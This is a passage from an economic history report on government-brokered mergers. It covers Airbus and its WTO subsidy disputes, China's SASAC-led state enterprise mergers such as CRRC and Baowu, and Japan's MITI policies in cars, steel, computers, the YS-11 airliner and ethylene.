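Airbus has done best on market share. In 2019 it delivered 863 airliners, more than twice as many as Boeing, although regulators kept Boeing's 737 MAX grounded for most of that year.

Airbus took much longer to make a profit. Baldwin and Krugman noted in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988) that it had lost money consistently since its founding. The company now reports annual revenue of €69.2 billion, with 68 percent of sales outside Europe (Airbus), and made a net profit of €4.2 billion in 2024. These figures include helicopters, defence and space, and do not show whether the governments earned a fair return on the early aircraft.

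The United States challenged the subsidies at the WTO, listing more than 300 instances over almost forty years (NUS Centre for International Law (2021)). In 2011 the appeal judges found that about $18 billion of subsidies had harmed Boeing, but that loans for the A380 were not banned export subsidies, according to International Business Times' *WTO gives mixed verdict on Airbus appeal*. The sum overstates the cost to taxpayers, because much of it was loans that Airbus had to repay if its aircraft sold. The WTO also found against American aid to Boeing. Airbus quotes a 2011 panel as concluding that Boeing could not have launched the 787 without illegal subsidies. The rulings did not determine whether Europe gained from its aid to Airbus.

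Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767. They assumed that the two aircraft were interchangeable, that the companies competed on quantity, as in the Cournot model, and that each spent $1.5 billion on development. In the simulation, every doubling of output cut a company's production costs by about 13 percent, and a 1 percent rise in price cut sales by 2 percent. To match actual sales in 1984, they had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17 percent higher than Boeing's at the same level of production experience.

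In their preferred version, airlines that could not buy an A300 would have waited for the 767 and paid over a third more for it. The table shows the A300's effect compared with a world without it, in millions of 1974 dollars at a 5 percent discount rate.

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| European buyers | +1,434 |
| European taxpayers | −1,471 |
| American buyers | +2,298 |
| Boeing | −5,277 |
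| Buyers elsewhere | +1,805 |
| World total | −1,211 |

Buyers gained from lower prices in every region, but Europe as a whole roughly broke even and the world lost. Europe's result depends heavily on the assumptions. It gains about half a billion dollars at a discount rate of 3 percent but loses almost $900 million at 10 percent. If buyers are less sensitive to price, the subsidy falls to $301 million and European buyers gain nearly $2 billion.

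In comments published with the study, the economist Richard Harris objected that it treated Boeing as unsubsidised despite the company's military work. Another economist, Catherine Mann, pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered the market if Airbus had not, in which case buyers benefited less from Airbus than the study estimated. The study also ends before the A320, which became far more successful than the A300.

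A later simulation by Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, took McDonnell Douglas into account. According to Seabright's summary in *National and European Champions*, Airbus would probably earn a comfortable return on the public money, mostly at Boeing's expense. Buyers would gain only modestly, because Airbus added one competitor but weakened another, and each manufacturer lost some economies of scale. Any gain to Europe therefore comes mainly from Airbus's profits in this simulation, rather than from cheaper aircraft as in the earlier one. Seabright acknowledges that the accounts needed for a rigorous answer do not exist.

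### Why Airbus did better than national champions

Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, was smaller than the American wide-bodied aircraft and cheaper to run than the narrow-bodied ones, and it had no close rival until the 767 arrived in 1982. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* gives attention to customers as the biggest reason for Airbus's success. France's computer champion and Britain's TSR-2, by contrast, were designed largely to suit their own governments.

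*Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (Nouveau, 2026) compares Airbus with other European projects, including Unidata, the computer venture that France left in 1975. Nouveau finds that cooperation works better when partners contribute different skills, lack attractive alternatives and expect a fair return. Airbus's partners made different parts of one aircraft, whereas Unidata's were all computer makers, and France had an American partner available. She also stresses that governments can create demand, but this explains less about Airbus, which had to win over foreign airlines.

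The aircraft industry may have suited state support. Seabright argues that airlines' needs are fairly simple to state: carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and at the lowest cost. Success then depends on spending heavily and not giving up, so a soft budget constraint can help. He thinks that few other industries are like this, and that politicians are generally worse than markets at ending failed projects. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, another international project, though it never found a market.

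Airbus is weak evidence for merging rivals. It entered the world market as a new competitor and had become Boeing's main challenger before its owners merged. EADS consolidated European companies, but they were already partners in airliners. Airbus may even have made an American merger easier. Seabright doubts that the US Justice Department would have let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas without Airbus as a competitor.

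Experience with Airbus has not made later cooperation easy. France and Germany gave up on a joint fighter in 2026 after Airbus and Dassault argued for months over their shares of the work, Reuters reported in *Airbus CEO 'not necessarily optimistic' on European defence cooperation*. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, concluded that Europe should build industries prepared to cooperate before trying to create "super-champions".

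### The satellite merger

In October 2025 Airbus, Thales and Leonardo announced that they would merge their space businesses to compete with companies such as SpaceX, which owns the Starlink satellite network (Kington 2025, *Airbus, Thales, Leonardo form European space giant amid global contest*). Airbus is to own 35 percent of the new company and the other two 32.5 percent each.

This plan, known as Project Bromo, is closer to a merger of rivals than the original Airbus was. Thales and Leonardo jointly own Thales Alenia Space, a satellite maker that competes with Airbus for many of the same contracts. European governments and their space agency buy many of these satellites, so they would have fewer bidders. The new company would not make launch rockets, although cheap launches are one of SpaceX's main advantages.

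The companies proposed the merger themselves, but governments are closely involved. The French state owns shares in Airbus and Thales, and the Italian state is Leonardo's largest shareholder. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed the plan in a speech before the companies had formally asked for approval, according to Euractiv's *Fusion des géants européens du spatial*. Duplaa (2026) reported in *Projet Bromo* that the competition commissioner was more cautious. By mid-October the Commission was planning a fast-track review (Mukhina, 2026, *EU fast-tracks merger of three European firms into one SpaceX rival*), and the German aviation site aero.de expected it to approve the deal (*EU-Kommission will "Project Bromo" durchwinken*, 2026).

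In Italy, the debate had already turned to who would run the merged company, which skills would stay in the country and what would happen to local suppliers, according to *Bromo, verso il via libera Ue* (Meta, 2026). If each country insists on keeping its own sites and specialities, the company will struggle to remove the duplication that the merger is supposed to end.

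## Case history: mergers of Chinese state-owned enterprises

The Chinese government usually controls both companies in the country's largest industrial mergers, whereas several governments and many private shareholders have a say in Europe's satellite merger. It controls them through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which it set up in 2003 to take over ownership powers that several government bodies had shared. SASAC began with 189 large companies, known as central enterprises, according to *SOE Megamergers Signal New Direction in China's Economic Policy* (O'Connor, 2018), a staff report for a US congressional commission. *China's Enduring Pursuit of State-Owned Enterprise Reform* (Leutert) counts more than 70 mergers among them between 2003 and 2010. By July 2025 there were 100 central enterprises, according to *Red and Green?* (Leutert and Zhu, 2026).

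### How SASAC arranges a merger

A central enterprise is usually a group of companies. SASAC typically owns all of the parent company, which controls subsidiaries that may sell some of their shares to the public. A 2008 law on state assets lets SASAC decide, as owner, to merge parent companies, though the most important mergers also need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. The legislature began revising this law in April 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets*.

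The Communist Party controls the managers' careers. Its Central Organization Department appoints the heads of the most important central enterprises, and SASAC appoints the rest. Leutert and Zhu studied the leaders of 20 state power companies between 2003 and 2022 and found that moves between state companies had become much more common since 2012, and that the authorities sometimes used such moves to ease a merger. A manager who hopes for a better post elsewhere in the state system has little reason to oppose a merger.

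SASAC cannot impose its plans at will. The heads of the largest groups hold the rank of vice-minister, and SASAC does not choose them. State media reported in 2017 that SASAC wanted to cut the number of central enterprises to 80, but there were 97 in 2018 and 100 in 2025. O'Connor reports that in January 2018 SASAC's chairman described the mergers as "a voluntary process".

### CSR and CNR become CRRC

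China's two large train makers, CSR and CNR, were a single company under the railway ministry until November 2000, when the government split it to encourage competition. By 2013 the two were almost the same size and equally profitable. Beijing Review (2014) quotes a researcher who pointed out that this made their merger unusual, because a successful state company normally took over a failing one.

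The official case for merging the train makers CSR and CNR again was that they undercut each other abroad. *Top train makers to merge* (Yang and Chu, 2014) describes a 2011 contest in Turkey in which CSR bid $2 million per car and CNR bid $1.2 million. CSR then bid even lower, but a South Korean company won the order. Two years later, CSR made an extremely low bid for Argentine orders that CNR had originally secured.

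The Chinese state controlled both companies, so instead of merging them it could have made them agree on one bidder for each project. Yang and Chu quote a rail expert, Wang Mengshu, who said that manufacturers in other countries usually made such agreements among themselves. But the Chinese state would have had to choose the bidder each time, and the losing company's managers would have had good reason to complain. The same problem had led British ministers to let two aircraft groups take turns.

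SASAC announced in September 2014 that it might merge the companies, according to Viard (2014), an economist. Both suspended trading in their shares on 27 October and signed an agreement on 30 December. CSR and CNR's *Joint Announcement* sets out the terms:

- CSR would issue 1.10 new shares for each CNR share and take over all of CNR's assets, debts, staff and contracts. At the average prices before the suspension, this gave holders of CNR's mainland shares about 5 percent more than the market price, and holders of its Hong Kong shares about 12 percent more.
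- Shareholders who voted against the merger could sell their shares for cash at the average market price.
- SASAC, the securities regulator and the shareholders of both companies had to approve the merger. Competition authorities in China and abroad also had to clear it.

The two state parent companies held 57 percent of CSR and 55 percent of CNR, and would together hold 56 percent of the new company. But CNR's independent Hong Kong shareholders voted separately, and could still block the merger by voting more than 10 percent of their shares against it. The state therefore had to offer terms that private investors would accept.

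The new company, CRRC, began operating on 1 June 2015 with 175,700 employees and more than 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Railway Gazette. *Merger of two Chinese rail manufacturing companies* (Bütikofer, 2016), a question to the European Commission, described CRRC as more than twice the size of its nearest competitor. European competition authorities had not objected to the merger.

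### CRRC's results

The table compares CRRC's 2025 figures, from its *2025 Annual Results Announcement* (2026), with the two companies' figures for their last full year before the merger agreement. Amounts are in billions of yuan, not adjusted for inflation.

| | CSR, 2013 | CNR, 2013 | Both, 2013 | CRRC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 96.5 | 96.8 | 193.3 | 273.1 |
| Profit for shareholders | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
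| Profit as share of revenue | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

CRRC's profit grew a little faster than its revenue, but this is weak evidence of savings from the merger. Over a third of its revenue now comes from a division that includes wind turbines, energy storage and other newer products. CRRC also sells 44 percent of its output to the state railway company, so its profit depends heavily on how much track China builds and how many trains it buys.

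Exports are a better test of the merger, since they were the main reason for it. In 2016 a CRRC manager set a target of earning a third of revenue abroad by 2025, according to *Europe-China rail competition* (Zhu, 2019). The share was about 9 percent in 2017 and only 13 percent in 2025. Exports may now be growing faster. CRRC (2026) reported about 65 billion yuan in new foreign orders for 2025, which was 37 percent more than the year before and almost a fifth of all its new orders.

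Zhu found that CRRC had completed only 63 percent of its signed export contracts in 2017. Foreign governments wanted local jobs, so the company built factories in the United States, India, Turkey and elsewhere, which raised its costs. The merger stopped the exporters from bidding against each other but did nothing about the demand for local jobs. These figures don't show whether CRRC now gets better prices abroad.

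The merger also gave foreign rivals a reason to combine. Siemens and Alstom announced in 2017 that they would merge their train businesses. Caixin's *Mega-Merger of European Train Kings Could Slow CRRC* (2017) reported that Alstom's new orders had fallen by 6 percent in the previous financial year and Siemens's by 22 percent, while CRRC's foreign train orders had grown by 40 percent. The European Commission blocked the Siemens-Alstom merger in February 2019. It thought Chinese suppliers would need a very long time to become credible competitors for European infrastructure contracts.

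### Steel, ships and rare earths

The government merged Baosteel and Wuhan Iron and Steel in December 2016, mainly to reduce surplus capacity. The new group, Baowu, made about 60 million tonnes of steel a year, second only to ArcelorMittal. Wuhan's listed company had lost 7.5 billion yuan in 2015, while Baosteel's had made a profit of about 1 billion.

Baowu went on to take over several more steelmakers, and in 2020 it became the world's largest, with an output of 115 million tonnes. But it grew by buying existing mills, and China did not make less steel overall. O'Connor notes that national output rose by 5.7 percent in 2017. Part of this rise was only on paper, because the government had closed illegal furnaces that official figures left out, and registered mills took over their customers. Even so, national output passed a billion tonnes in 2020. Baowu's size did not protect it when China's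 property slump reduced demand for steel. Its main listed company's earnings fell from 23.6 billion yuan in 2021 to 7.4 billion in 2024.

China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) and China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC) had also been one organisation until the government split it in 1999. They were the country's two largest state shipbuilders by capacity when they announced plans to merge in July 2019, according to China Daily's *Central SOEs down to 96 after restructuring*. The merged group had about 310,000 employees and assets of 790 billion yuan. The merger was meant to end duplicated work and help the group compete better with South Korean yards. The group also builds most of the Chinese navy's large ships.

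China's share of the world's completed shipbuilding tonnage rose from 37 percent in 2019 to about 56 percent in 2024. The merger does not explain all of this rise, because private yards such as Yangzijiang also grew and a worldwide shipping boom filled order books. The merged group was also slow to integrate, and combined its two main listed shipbuilding companies only in 2025.

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In December 2021 the government combined the rare earth businesses of Chinalco, China Minmetals and the city of Ganzhou into China Rare Earth Group, to coordinate mining and processing more closely and gain more influence over prices. The new group received well over half of the national mining quota for the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, and by 2024 it and one other company held all the country's rare earth quotas.

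Prices nevertheless fell steeply after early 2022, and the group's listed company lost 287 million yuan in 2024. In April 2025 China gained far more leverage by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, which disrupted foreign car factories within weeks. Fewer producers may make smuggling easier to police, but the government could have required the same licences from six companies as from two.

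### Aims beyond profit

Profit is a poor measure of several of these mergers, because the state wanted other things from them. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026) describes a plan for central enterprises to do more in defence equipment, energy and raw materials, and basic infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. A shipbuilder that keeps a naval yard open between orders will earn less, but may still be doing what its owner wants. Closing a steel mill also costs the steelmaker money up front.

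Each of these aims has its own measure, such as export prices for trains, closed capacity for steel, or delivered warships for shipyards. The evidence on these measures is mixed for trains and poor for steel. Public figures for warships do not separate the merger's effect from that of a larger navy budget.

Mergers also serve a political purpose. Leutert argues that China's leaders prefer mergers to the alternatives because selling state assets raises suspicions of corruption and bankruptcies cause layoffs that could lead to unrest. O'Connor adds that larger groups are easier for the Party to control. If so, the government might consider a merger successful even if it saved no money.

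### Debts, duplication and competition

O'Connor mainly objects that the mergers relieved debt only temporarily. SASAC had banned industrial central enterprises from borrowing if their debts exceeded 70 percent of their assets. Suppose a company at 80 percent merges with one of the same size at 50 percent. The merged company is at 65 percent and may borrow again, although neither company has repaid any debt. The stronger company's future profits now have to cover the weaker one's debts, so the weaker company still has a soft budget constraint, but another company pays for its rescue instead of the treasury.

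Critics also say that mergers leave overlapping units in place. Wang expected the train merger to affect the headquarters and not the factories, and Zhu wrote in 2019 that CRRC still had excess capacity. Baowu's 30 main subsidiaries still listed more than 300 integration projects in 2026, ten years after the first merger. By contrast, CGTN's *China progresses in improving organizational structure of central SOEs* (2019) reported that central enterprises had dealt with 1,957 "zombie" or severely troubled companies and eliminated over 14,000 legal entities, more than a quarter of the total. However, a group can abolish a legal entity and keep its factory running.

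The loss of competition at home is harder to judge, because observers disagree about how much the two train makers competed before the merger. Asian Century Institute's *China's trainmaker monopoly* argues that intense rivalry after 2000 improved both companies' technology and helped their business grow almost tenfold. But Yang and Chu write that the two mostly served separate regions on either side of the Yangtze. If they are right, the merger removed less competition than it seemed to, and much of the earlier growth came from China's huge railway programme.

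CRRC's main customer, a state company that buys almost all of China's main-line trains, is also large enough to bargain hard with a single supplier. City metro operators are smaller and should be easier to overcharge, but CRRC's gross margin in 2025 was lower in urban transit (20 percent) than in railway equipment (26 percent). The products are too different for this comparison to be conclusive, but it gives no sign that cities pay monopoly prices.

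State companies as a whole earned 3.9 percent on their assets at the end of 2017, compared with 9.9 percent for private companies, according to Leutert. The state figure includes thousands of local companies that never merged, so the comparison is better evidence about state ownership than about mergers. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of merging by comparing many Chinese firms, including tobacco companies.

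### The mergers of 2025 and 2026

Recent policy relies less on merging whole groups and more on moving individual businesses between them. People's Daily Online's *央企专业化整合更趋“强优新”* (2026) reports that central enterprises carried out more than 1,100 such integration projects between the start of 2025 and early December 2026, involving about 6.8 trillion yuan in assets. More than 380 of them were in new industries that the government considers strategic. For comparison, the central enterprises had over 95 trillion yuan in total assets at the end of 2025, according to SunSirs' *SASAC Advances Strategic Establishment and Restructuring of New Central Enterprises* (2026).

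Britain's IRC preferred to merge whole companies. SASAC can move single businesses more easily because it does not have to negotiate a price between hostile owners.

Whole groups still merge occasionally. In January 2026 the government approved a merger of the oil company Sinopec with China National Aviation Fuel, which supplies airports. The deal joined a refiner to a distributor and was not mainly a merger of rivals.

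SASAC has also begun to repeat some of its critics' objections. In November 2026 its deputy head, Li Zhen, told officials to guard against "rescue-type" mergers and to be clear about how far a bailout should go, according to Xinhua's *新一轮国资国企改革全面实施* (2026). Baosteel's takeover of Wuhan would have been hard to justify under that guidance. Li also told officials to stop routinely letting the bigger company absorb the smaller one, and to build each merger around the more innovative company.

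### Splitting state monopolies

China has also broken up state companies. Besides splitting its train and ship builders, it divided the national power company into two grid companies and five generators, and its fixed-line telephone monopoly into northern and southern companies, both in 2002. O'Connor concludes that efforts to promote competition in this period largely failed to make state companies more efficient. One likely reason is that the state owned all the rivals, so it lost money on both sides of a price war and could end it by merging them. Two of the five generators later merged with other state companies, one in 2015 and one in 2017.

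The government still sometimes chooses to split businesses rather than merge them. In early 2025 the parent companies of two state carmakers, Dongfeng and Changan, announced restructuring plans that many investors took as the first step towards a merger. That June the government instead split Changan from its parent, an arms manufacturer, and made it a separate central enterprise.

China has not merged its leading AI developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with each other, and SASAC owns none of them, so it cannot combine them as it did CSR and CNR. Under the plan for 2026 to 2030, central enterprises are to invest in computing networks and bring AI into their own industries.

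## Comparison: one Japanese ministry and five industries

China's SASAC can merge companies because the state owns them. Japan's MITI did not own the carmakers, steelmakers or computer makers it wanted to combine in the 1960s, so it had to rely on permits, loans and persuasion. MITI wanted fewer and larger firms in every industry, but the results ranged from successful exporters to an airliner that lost billions of yen. Comparing these industries can suggest which conditions mattered, and that is hard to learn from a single case.

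### MITI's aims and tools

MITI worried about what Japanese officials called "excessive competition". With too many firms, none would gain much from economies of scale, and they might cut prices until some went bankrupt. Officials thought this would leave Japanese firms defenceless once the country opened up to imports and foreign investment. *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther 1990) describes an objection by the economist Martin Bronfenbrenner. He thought government controls were the main cause of excessive competition, because firms built too much capacity when they expected the state to protect their profits.

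According to Shimamoto, MITI usually began by proposing a single state-sponsored company to develop, make and sell a product. If that was impossible, it tried to favour a few large firms, or to group or merge them. Its last choice was to combine only some of the firms' activities, such as research or sales.

Control over foreign currency was MITI's strongest tool in the 1950s. Okazaki (2017), in *Development state evolving*, reports that 70 to 80 percent of the government's foreign-currency budget was for goods whose imports MITI could limit and divide among individual firms. Other countries and the International Monetary Fund objected to this system, and the government abolished the budget in April 1964. It kept import quotas on some goods, but MITI had to rely more on cheap loans, tax relief and advice.

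### Cars

In 1950 Toyota and Nissan made 83 percent of Japan's passenger cars. By 1960 their share had fallen to 59 percent, and by 1964 the country had eleven carmakers. In May 1961 MITI proposed to divide the industry into three groups, one each for mass-market cars, sports and luxury cars, and minicars. Each group would have two or three firms, according to Toyota's *Liberalization of Car Imports*, and no firm could make another group's cars. Genther thinks the plan would probably have left only Toyota and Nissan in the mass market.

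In December 1962 a committee that included the presidents of the major carmakers endorsed mergers and limits on new entrants. The presidents agreed there were too many firms, but none wanted to give up their own.

MITI then sought legal powers through the Specified Industries bill of 1963, which covered cars, petrochemicals, special steel and several other industries. The bill would have let MITI promote mergers with tax relief, bank loans and exemptions from antitrust law. The Fair Trade Commission, Japan's competition authority, feared the bill would weaken antitrust law. Banks did not want MITI to interfere with the companies they financed, and the main business federation opposed giving the ministry more power. The bill came before the Diet, Japan's parliament, three times in 1963 and 1964 but never passed.

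Honda, the country's largest motorcycle maker, did not yet make cars, and MITI's plan to limit the number of carmakers would have shut it out. Partly because of the proposed law, Honda showed a prototype sports car and a small truck in October 1962. It began selling its first car a year later, but had not tested it fully and had to withdraw and redesign it. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, later complained that MITI had delayed the company by at least a year. But the plan had also given the company a reason to hurry.

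MITI helped arrange one large merger. Prince, which made about 7 percent of Japan's passenger cars, was in financial trouble, and its bank had failed to interest Mazda in a merger. The trade minister, Yoshio Sakurauchi, approached Toyota, which declined, and then Nissan, which agreed. The merger took effect in August 1966, and the state-owned Japan Development Bank lent Nissan 8 billion yen ($22 million). Toyota's *Capital Liberalization and Automotive Industry Reorganization* quotes Eiji Toyoda, later the company's president, as saying that the Fair Trade Commission approved the merger because the merged company would still have a smaller market share than Toyota. Toyoda concluded that Toyota, as the market leader, was not free to merge with anyone.

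MITI had little financial influence over healthier carmakers. The bank's merger loans totaled 11.9 billion yen, less than a sixth of what Mitsubishi alone invested in its vehicle business between 1966 and 1969. With MITI's support, Mitsubishi tried to combine with Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries, but Fuji feared that Mitsubishi would absorb it and joined Nissan's group instead. Isuzu also drew back.

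In 1968 MITI considered organising the car industry around only Toyota and Nissan, which gave the smaller carmakers a reason to look for foreign partners. In May 1969 Mitsubishi announced a joint venture with Chrysler, which was to own 35 percent of it. Isuzu later formed an alliance with General Motors, and Mazda with Ford. MITI had promoted mergers partly to keep American companies from taking over Japanese ones, but this plan helped bring American carmakers into the Japanese industry.

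The industry did well despite the failure of most of these plans. American imports of Japanese cars rose from 1,806 in 1960 to 422,464 in 1970. MITI deserves some of the credit, because it had restricted car imports since 1954 and did not open the market until October 1965. But the protected carmakers competed with each other. They cut prices by about 10 percent in 1963 and 1964, according to Toyota, and imports stayed below 3 percent of the market.

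### Steel

MITI's best-known confrontation with a company was over a production cut. In July 1965 the six largest steelmakers agreed to cut output to 90 percent of the previous winter's level and asked MITI to endorse the agreement. Sumitomo Metal had invested heavily and exported more than the others, so it wanted exports left out of the quotas. In November it announced it would ignore its quota. MITI threatened to restrict Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their furnaces.

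In *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo won, though many scholars have written that it gave in. MITI continued to allow Sumitomo enough coal for its quota. The company planned to exceed the quota by only 10 percent, so its two-month coal reserve could have covered the extra production for twenty months.

In January 1966 they reached a settlement. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry ignored the exports, which was what Sumitomo most wanted, and took only the 33,000 tons of extra domestic production off its next quota. That August Sumitomo said it would not obey the limits beyond September, and MITI ended them within days.

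The dispute later added to the pressure for a merger, according to *1950年代住友金属工業の鋳鋼一貫企業化過程*, a study of Sumitomo's growth. The two largest steelmakers, Yawata and Fuji, had been one company until the American occupation authorities broke it up in 1950, according to The Press' *Japanese Plan Steel Merger* (1968). In 1966 their heads agreed in principle to reunite and told the trade minister, according to The Shashi's *Nippon Steel*. Yawata's president, Yoshihiro Inayama, had resented a rule that allowed his company, with 100,000 employees, only as many new furnaces as a much smaller rival. The merger that created Nippon Steel is a doubtful example of state brokering because the firms wanted it themselves.

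The plan became public in April 1968. Ninety economists objected that competition did more than size to encourage innovation. The Fair Trade Commission eventually limited its objections to four products, and the companies reduced their market shares in heavy rails, tinplate and foundry iron, according to Time's *Japan*. The merger went ahead in 1970. The other large steelmakers did not seriously oppose it, and Sumitomo's president said they were strong enough to withstand any competition. They may also have expected to benefit, as firms outside a merger do in the merger paradox.

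Fukasawa and Ohashi (2025), in *Investment Dynamics and Merger Policy*, compared the merger of Yawata and Fuji into Nippon Steel with a simulation in which the two firms stayed separate. They estimate that the merger raised steel prices by only about 0.8 percent and cut the merged firm's cost of making an extra tonne by about 22 percent. Nippon Steel invested less than the two firms would have separately, while its rivals invested more. The steelmakers gained several times as much as buyers lost, but the overall gain disappears without the cost savings.

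The cost estimate is therefore crucial, but it is uncertain. *Evaluating the Merger and its Remedies in a Dynamic Environment* (Ohashi, Nakamura and Myojo, 2010), an earlier version of the study, found an efficiency gain of only 4.1 percent. Fukasawa and Ohashi had no direct data on costs, so they inferred them from market shares with a Cournot model, in which a firm with a large share must have low costs. In this model, a merged firm normally loses market share unless its costs fall. Nippon Steel made 45 percent of the large steelmakers' output in 1970, the same share as Yawata and Fuji had together the year before, so the model implies that its costs fell. If it kept its share for another reason, the savings were smaller than estimated.

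### Computers

In 1960 MITI proposed a single state-sponsored company to make computers. In 1961 foreign machines still made up 79 percent, by value, of the computers delivered in Japan. The manufacturers refused to give up control of production and sales, and MITI instead left production to them, paid for joint research and helped set up a leasing company.

The leasing company, the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), began in August 1961 with money from seven manufacturers. IBM rented out its computers and could wait years to recover the cost of each one, but Japanese makers could not wait that long. JECC bought their computers, paying them at once, and rented the machines to customers.

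When a rental ended, however, the maker had to take the computer back and pay JECC its remaining book value. Suppose JECC bought a computer for 100 million yen and reduced its book value by 20 million a year. If the customer returned it after two years because IBM had a better machine, the maker would owe JECC 60 million yen for a computer that few others wanted. Charging JECC more at the start would not help, because a higher price also meant a higher book value. So makers still had to build computers that customers would want to keep renting.

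Firms also kept competing when they did research together. With FONTAC, NEC, Fujitsu and Oki tried to match IBM's 7040 and 7044. Shimamoto argues that working together showed each firm what its rivals could do, which gave it more reason to outdo them.

In 1971 MITI asked the six remaining computer makers to form three pairs, once again partly to satisfy the finance ministry. The government planned to spend 34.1 billion yen over three years. The paired firms developed new models to compete with IBM's System 370 but did not merge. MITI later supported joint research again in its VLSI chip project, and Japanese electronics firms did not turn to mergers in memory chips until Elpida.

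From 1968 Japanese computers outsold foreign ones in Japan, though IBM still had the largest share of any single company in 1970, at 32 percent. Japanese makers were helped by JECC and FONTAC, and also by IBM's 1960 agreement to license its basic patents to Japanese firms and delay production in Japan. MITI also restricted imports, and public buyers favoured domestic machines. By August 1963 Japan's national universities had twenty Japanese computers and one foreign one.

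### The YS-11 airliner

MITI got the single company it wanted in civil aircraft. In 1959 it set up the Nihon Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation (NAMC) to develop and sell the YS-11, a medium-sized airliner. By 1967 the government had provided 54 percent of NAMC's capital. The six manufacturers that made the parts together held about 20 percent of its shares. They did not resist the plan but had little enthusiasm for it, since military work made up 89 percent of the industry's output in 1959.

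NAMC bought the engines and materials, gave them to the manufacturers, and paid them their production costs plus a profit. Arrow had compared this kind of cost-plus arrangement to insurance. Mitsubishi, the largest of the six, owned only about a tenth of NAMC, so it bore only about 10 yen of every 100 yen it added to its bill. The manufacturers did not compete to design the aircraft and had little reason to tell NAMC what airlines wanted.

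NAMC did not open a sales department until February 1963, six months after the YS-11's first flight, and gave it ten employees. Japanese airlines were reluctant to buy the plane because foreign aircraft performed better for the money. By the end of the 1969 financial year, NAMC's accumulated losses exceeded its capital by 8.6 billion yen, and it lost another 14.5 billion the next year. The manufacturers argued that the government should pay, since they had only followed NAMC's instructions. They later made parts for Boeing instead.

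### The ethylene rule

In petrochemicals, MITI favoured a few large firms. Four companies were making ethylene by the end of the 1950s, but MITI approved five more in the early 1960s. To keep out others, it raised the minimum size of a new plant from 100,000 tons a year in 1965 to 300,000 in 1967. The established producers supported the higher standard because they expected the cost to deter newcomers.

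Three new groups nevertheless won approval, although the rule made each of them build a much larger plant. Five existing producers received permission for a second site. At the minimum size, these eight projects alone would add 2.4 million tons of capacity.

Some firms got around the rule, as Tonen had with its lopsided plant. Shimamoto also cites research that blames official forecasts, which overestimated demand from 1968 on. MITI had little reason to refuse large projects if it expected their output to sell. The recession and oil crisis of the 1970s then left the industry with far too much capacity, and firms formed cartels to scrap plants.

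### Comparing the five

| Industry | MITI's leverage | Firms' ability to refuse | Competition left in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Import protection, small loans | High, except for weak firms such as Prince | Several large and small makers | Rapid growth in exports |
| Steel | Coal quotas, weak in practice | High | Five large makers after 1970 | Probably lower costs, with slightly higher prices |
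| Computers | Subsidies, leasing, import controls | Enough to reject a single company | Six makers, in three research pairs | Domestic makers overtook imports |
| Airliner | State money and control of the project | Little reason to refuse | None between Japanese makers | Heavy losses |
| Ethylene | Building permits | Low, but firms could meet or evade the standard | Many producers | Too much capacity |

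MITI did not get better results where it had more leverage. It had the most control over the airliner, which was the clearest commercial failure. Competition alone was not enough either, since ethylene had plenty of producers and still did not succeed.

Who paid for mistakes seems to have mattered more. The YS-11 airliner and computers make the closest comparison, because MITI set up jointly owned companies for both within about two years of each other, when Japan was far behind the United States in both industries. NAMC paid the aircraft makers however badly the YS-11 sold, whereas computer makers had to buy back machines that customers returned. The ethylene producers also risked their own money, but they relied on the same mistaken forecasts as MITI.

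### The debate over MITI

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson presented MITI favourably in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He used the ministry as the model of a "developmental state", in which capable officials guide private firms towards industries that will make the country richer. In his view, control over foreign currency was MITI's most important tool, and officials used it to build industries that private investors might have neglected.

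Miwa and Ramseyer reject almost all of this. They argue that Japanese voters elected politicians who opposed heavy intervention and who gave officials little power over investment or production. They found no case before the Sumitomo dispute in which MITI had even threatened to use its currency powers to enforce an unrelated policy. When MITI did so four years later, a court ruled against it.

The fate of the Specified Industries bill supports them, because politicians did not give MITI any of the extra power it asked for. But they go too far in claiming that the government never tried to promote growth by intervening. It restricted car imports, subsidised computers and paid for an airliner.

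Okazaki takes a position between the two. He thinks industrial policy helped Japan become rich, but only because others limited MITI's excesses. Banks, business groups and politicians stopped it from reorganising the car industry by law, and foreign pressure made it open markets. Computers fit this argument, since the manufacturers' refusal led to JECC and FONTAC. The YS-11 also fits, since it met little resistance from the firms and failed.

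Resistance to MITI was not always so useful. The ethylene newcomers defied its wish for fewer producers, and the industry ended up with too many plants. MITI could also be slow to correct its policies. According to Okazaki, it kept supporting coal mining after heavy oil became much cheaper in 1958, and accepted the industry's gradual closure only in 1967.

### The limits of comparing industries

Comparing industries under one ministry in one country avoids some problems of comparing countries, such as different laws and political systems. But the industries still differed in many ways. For example, public bodies in Japan could buy Japanese computers, while the YS-11's makers had to find customers abroad, where the government had no influence. The oil crisis also hit ethylene harder than computers because ethylene is made from oil.

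MITI proposed the computer company when it still controlled foreign currency, but was promoting car mergers after it had lost much of that control. Differences between the two cases may therefore reflect MITI's powers at the time more than the industry.

A firm's ability to refuse may also be a sign of its strength. Honda could defy MITI because its motorcycles sold well, while Prince accepted a merger because it was short of money. If strong firms are more likely both to refuse and to succeed, their success doesn't prove that refusing was wise, or that a merger would have harmed them. Five industries are too few to tell whether firms succeeded because they refused or because they were already strong.

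All five industries had some protection or support from the state, so comparing them cannot show how much that help contributed to their growth or how a Japanese industry would have developed without MITI.

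## Comparison: memory chips and displays in Japan and South Korea

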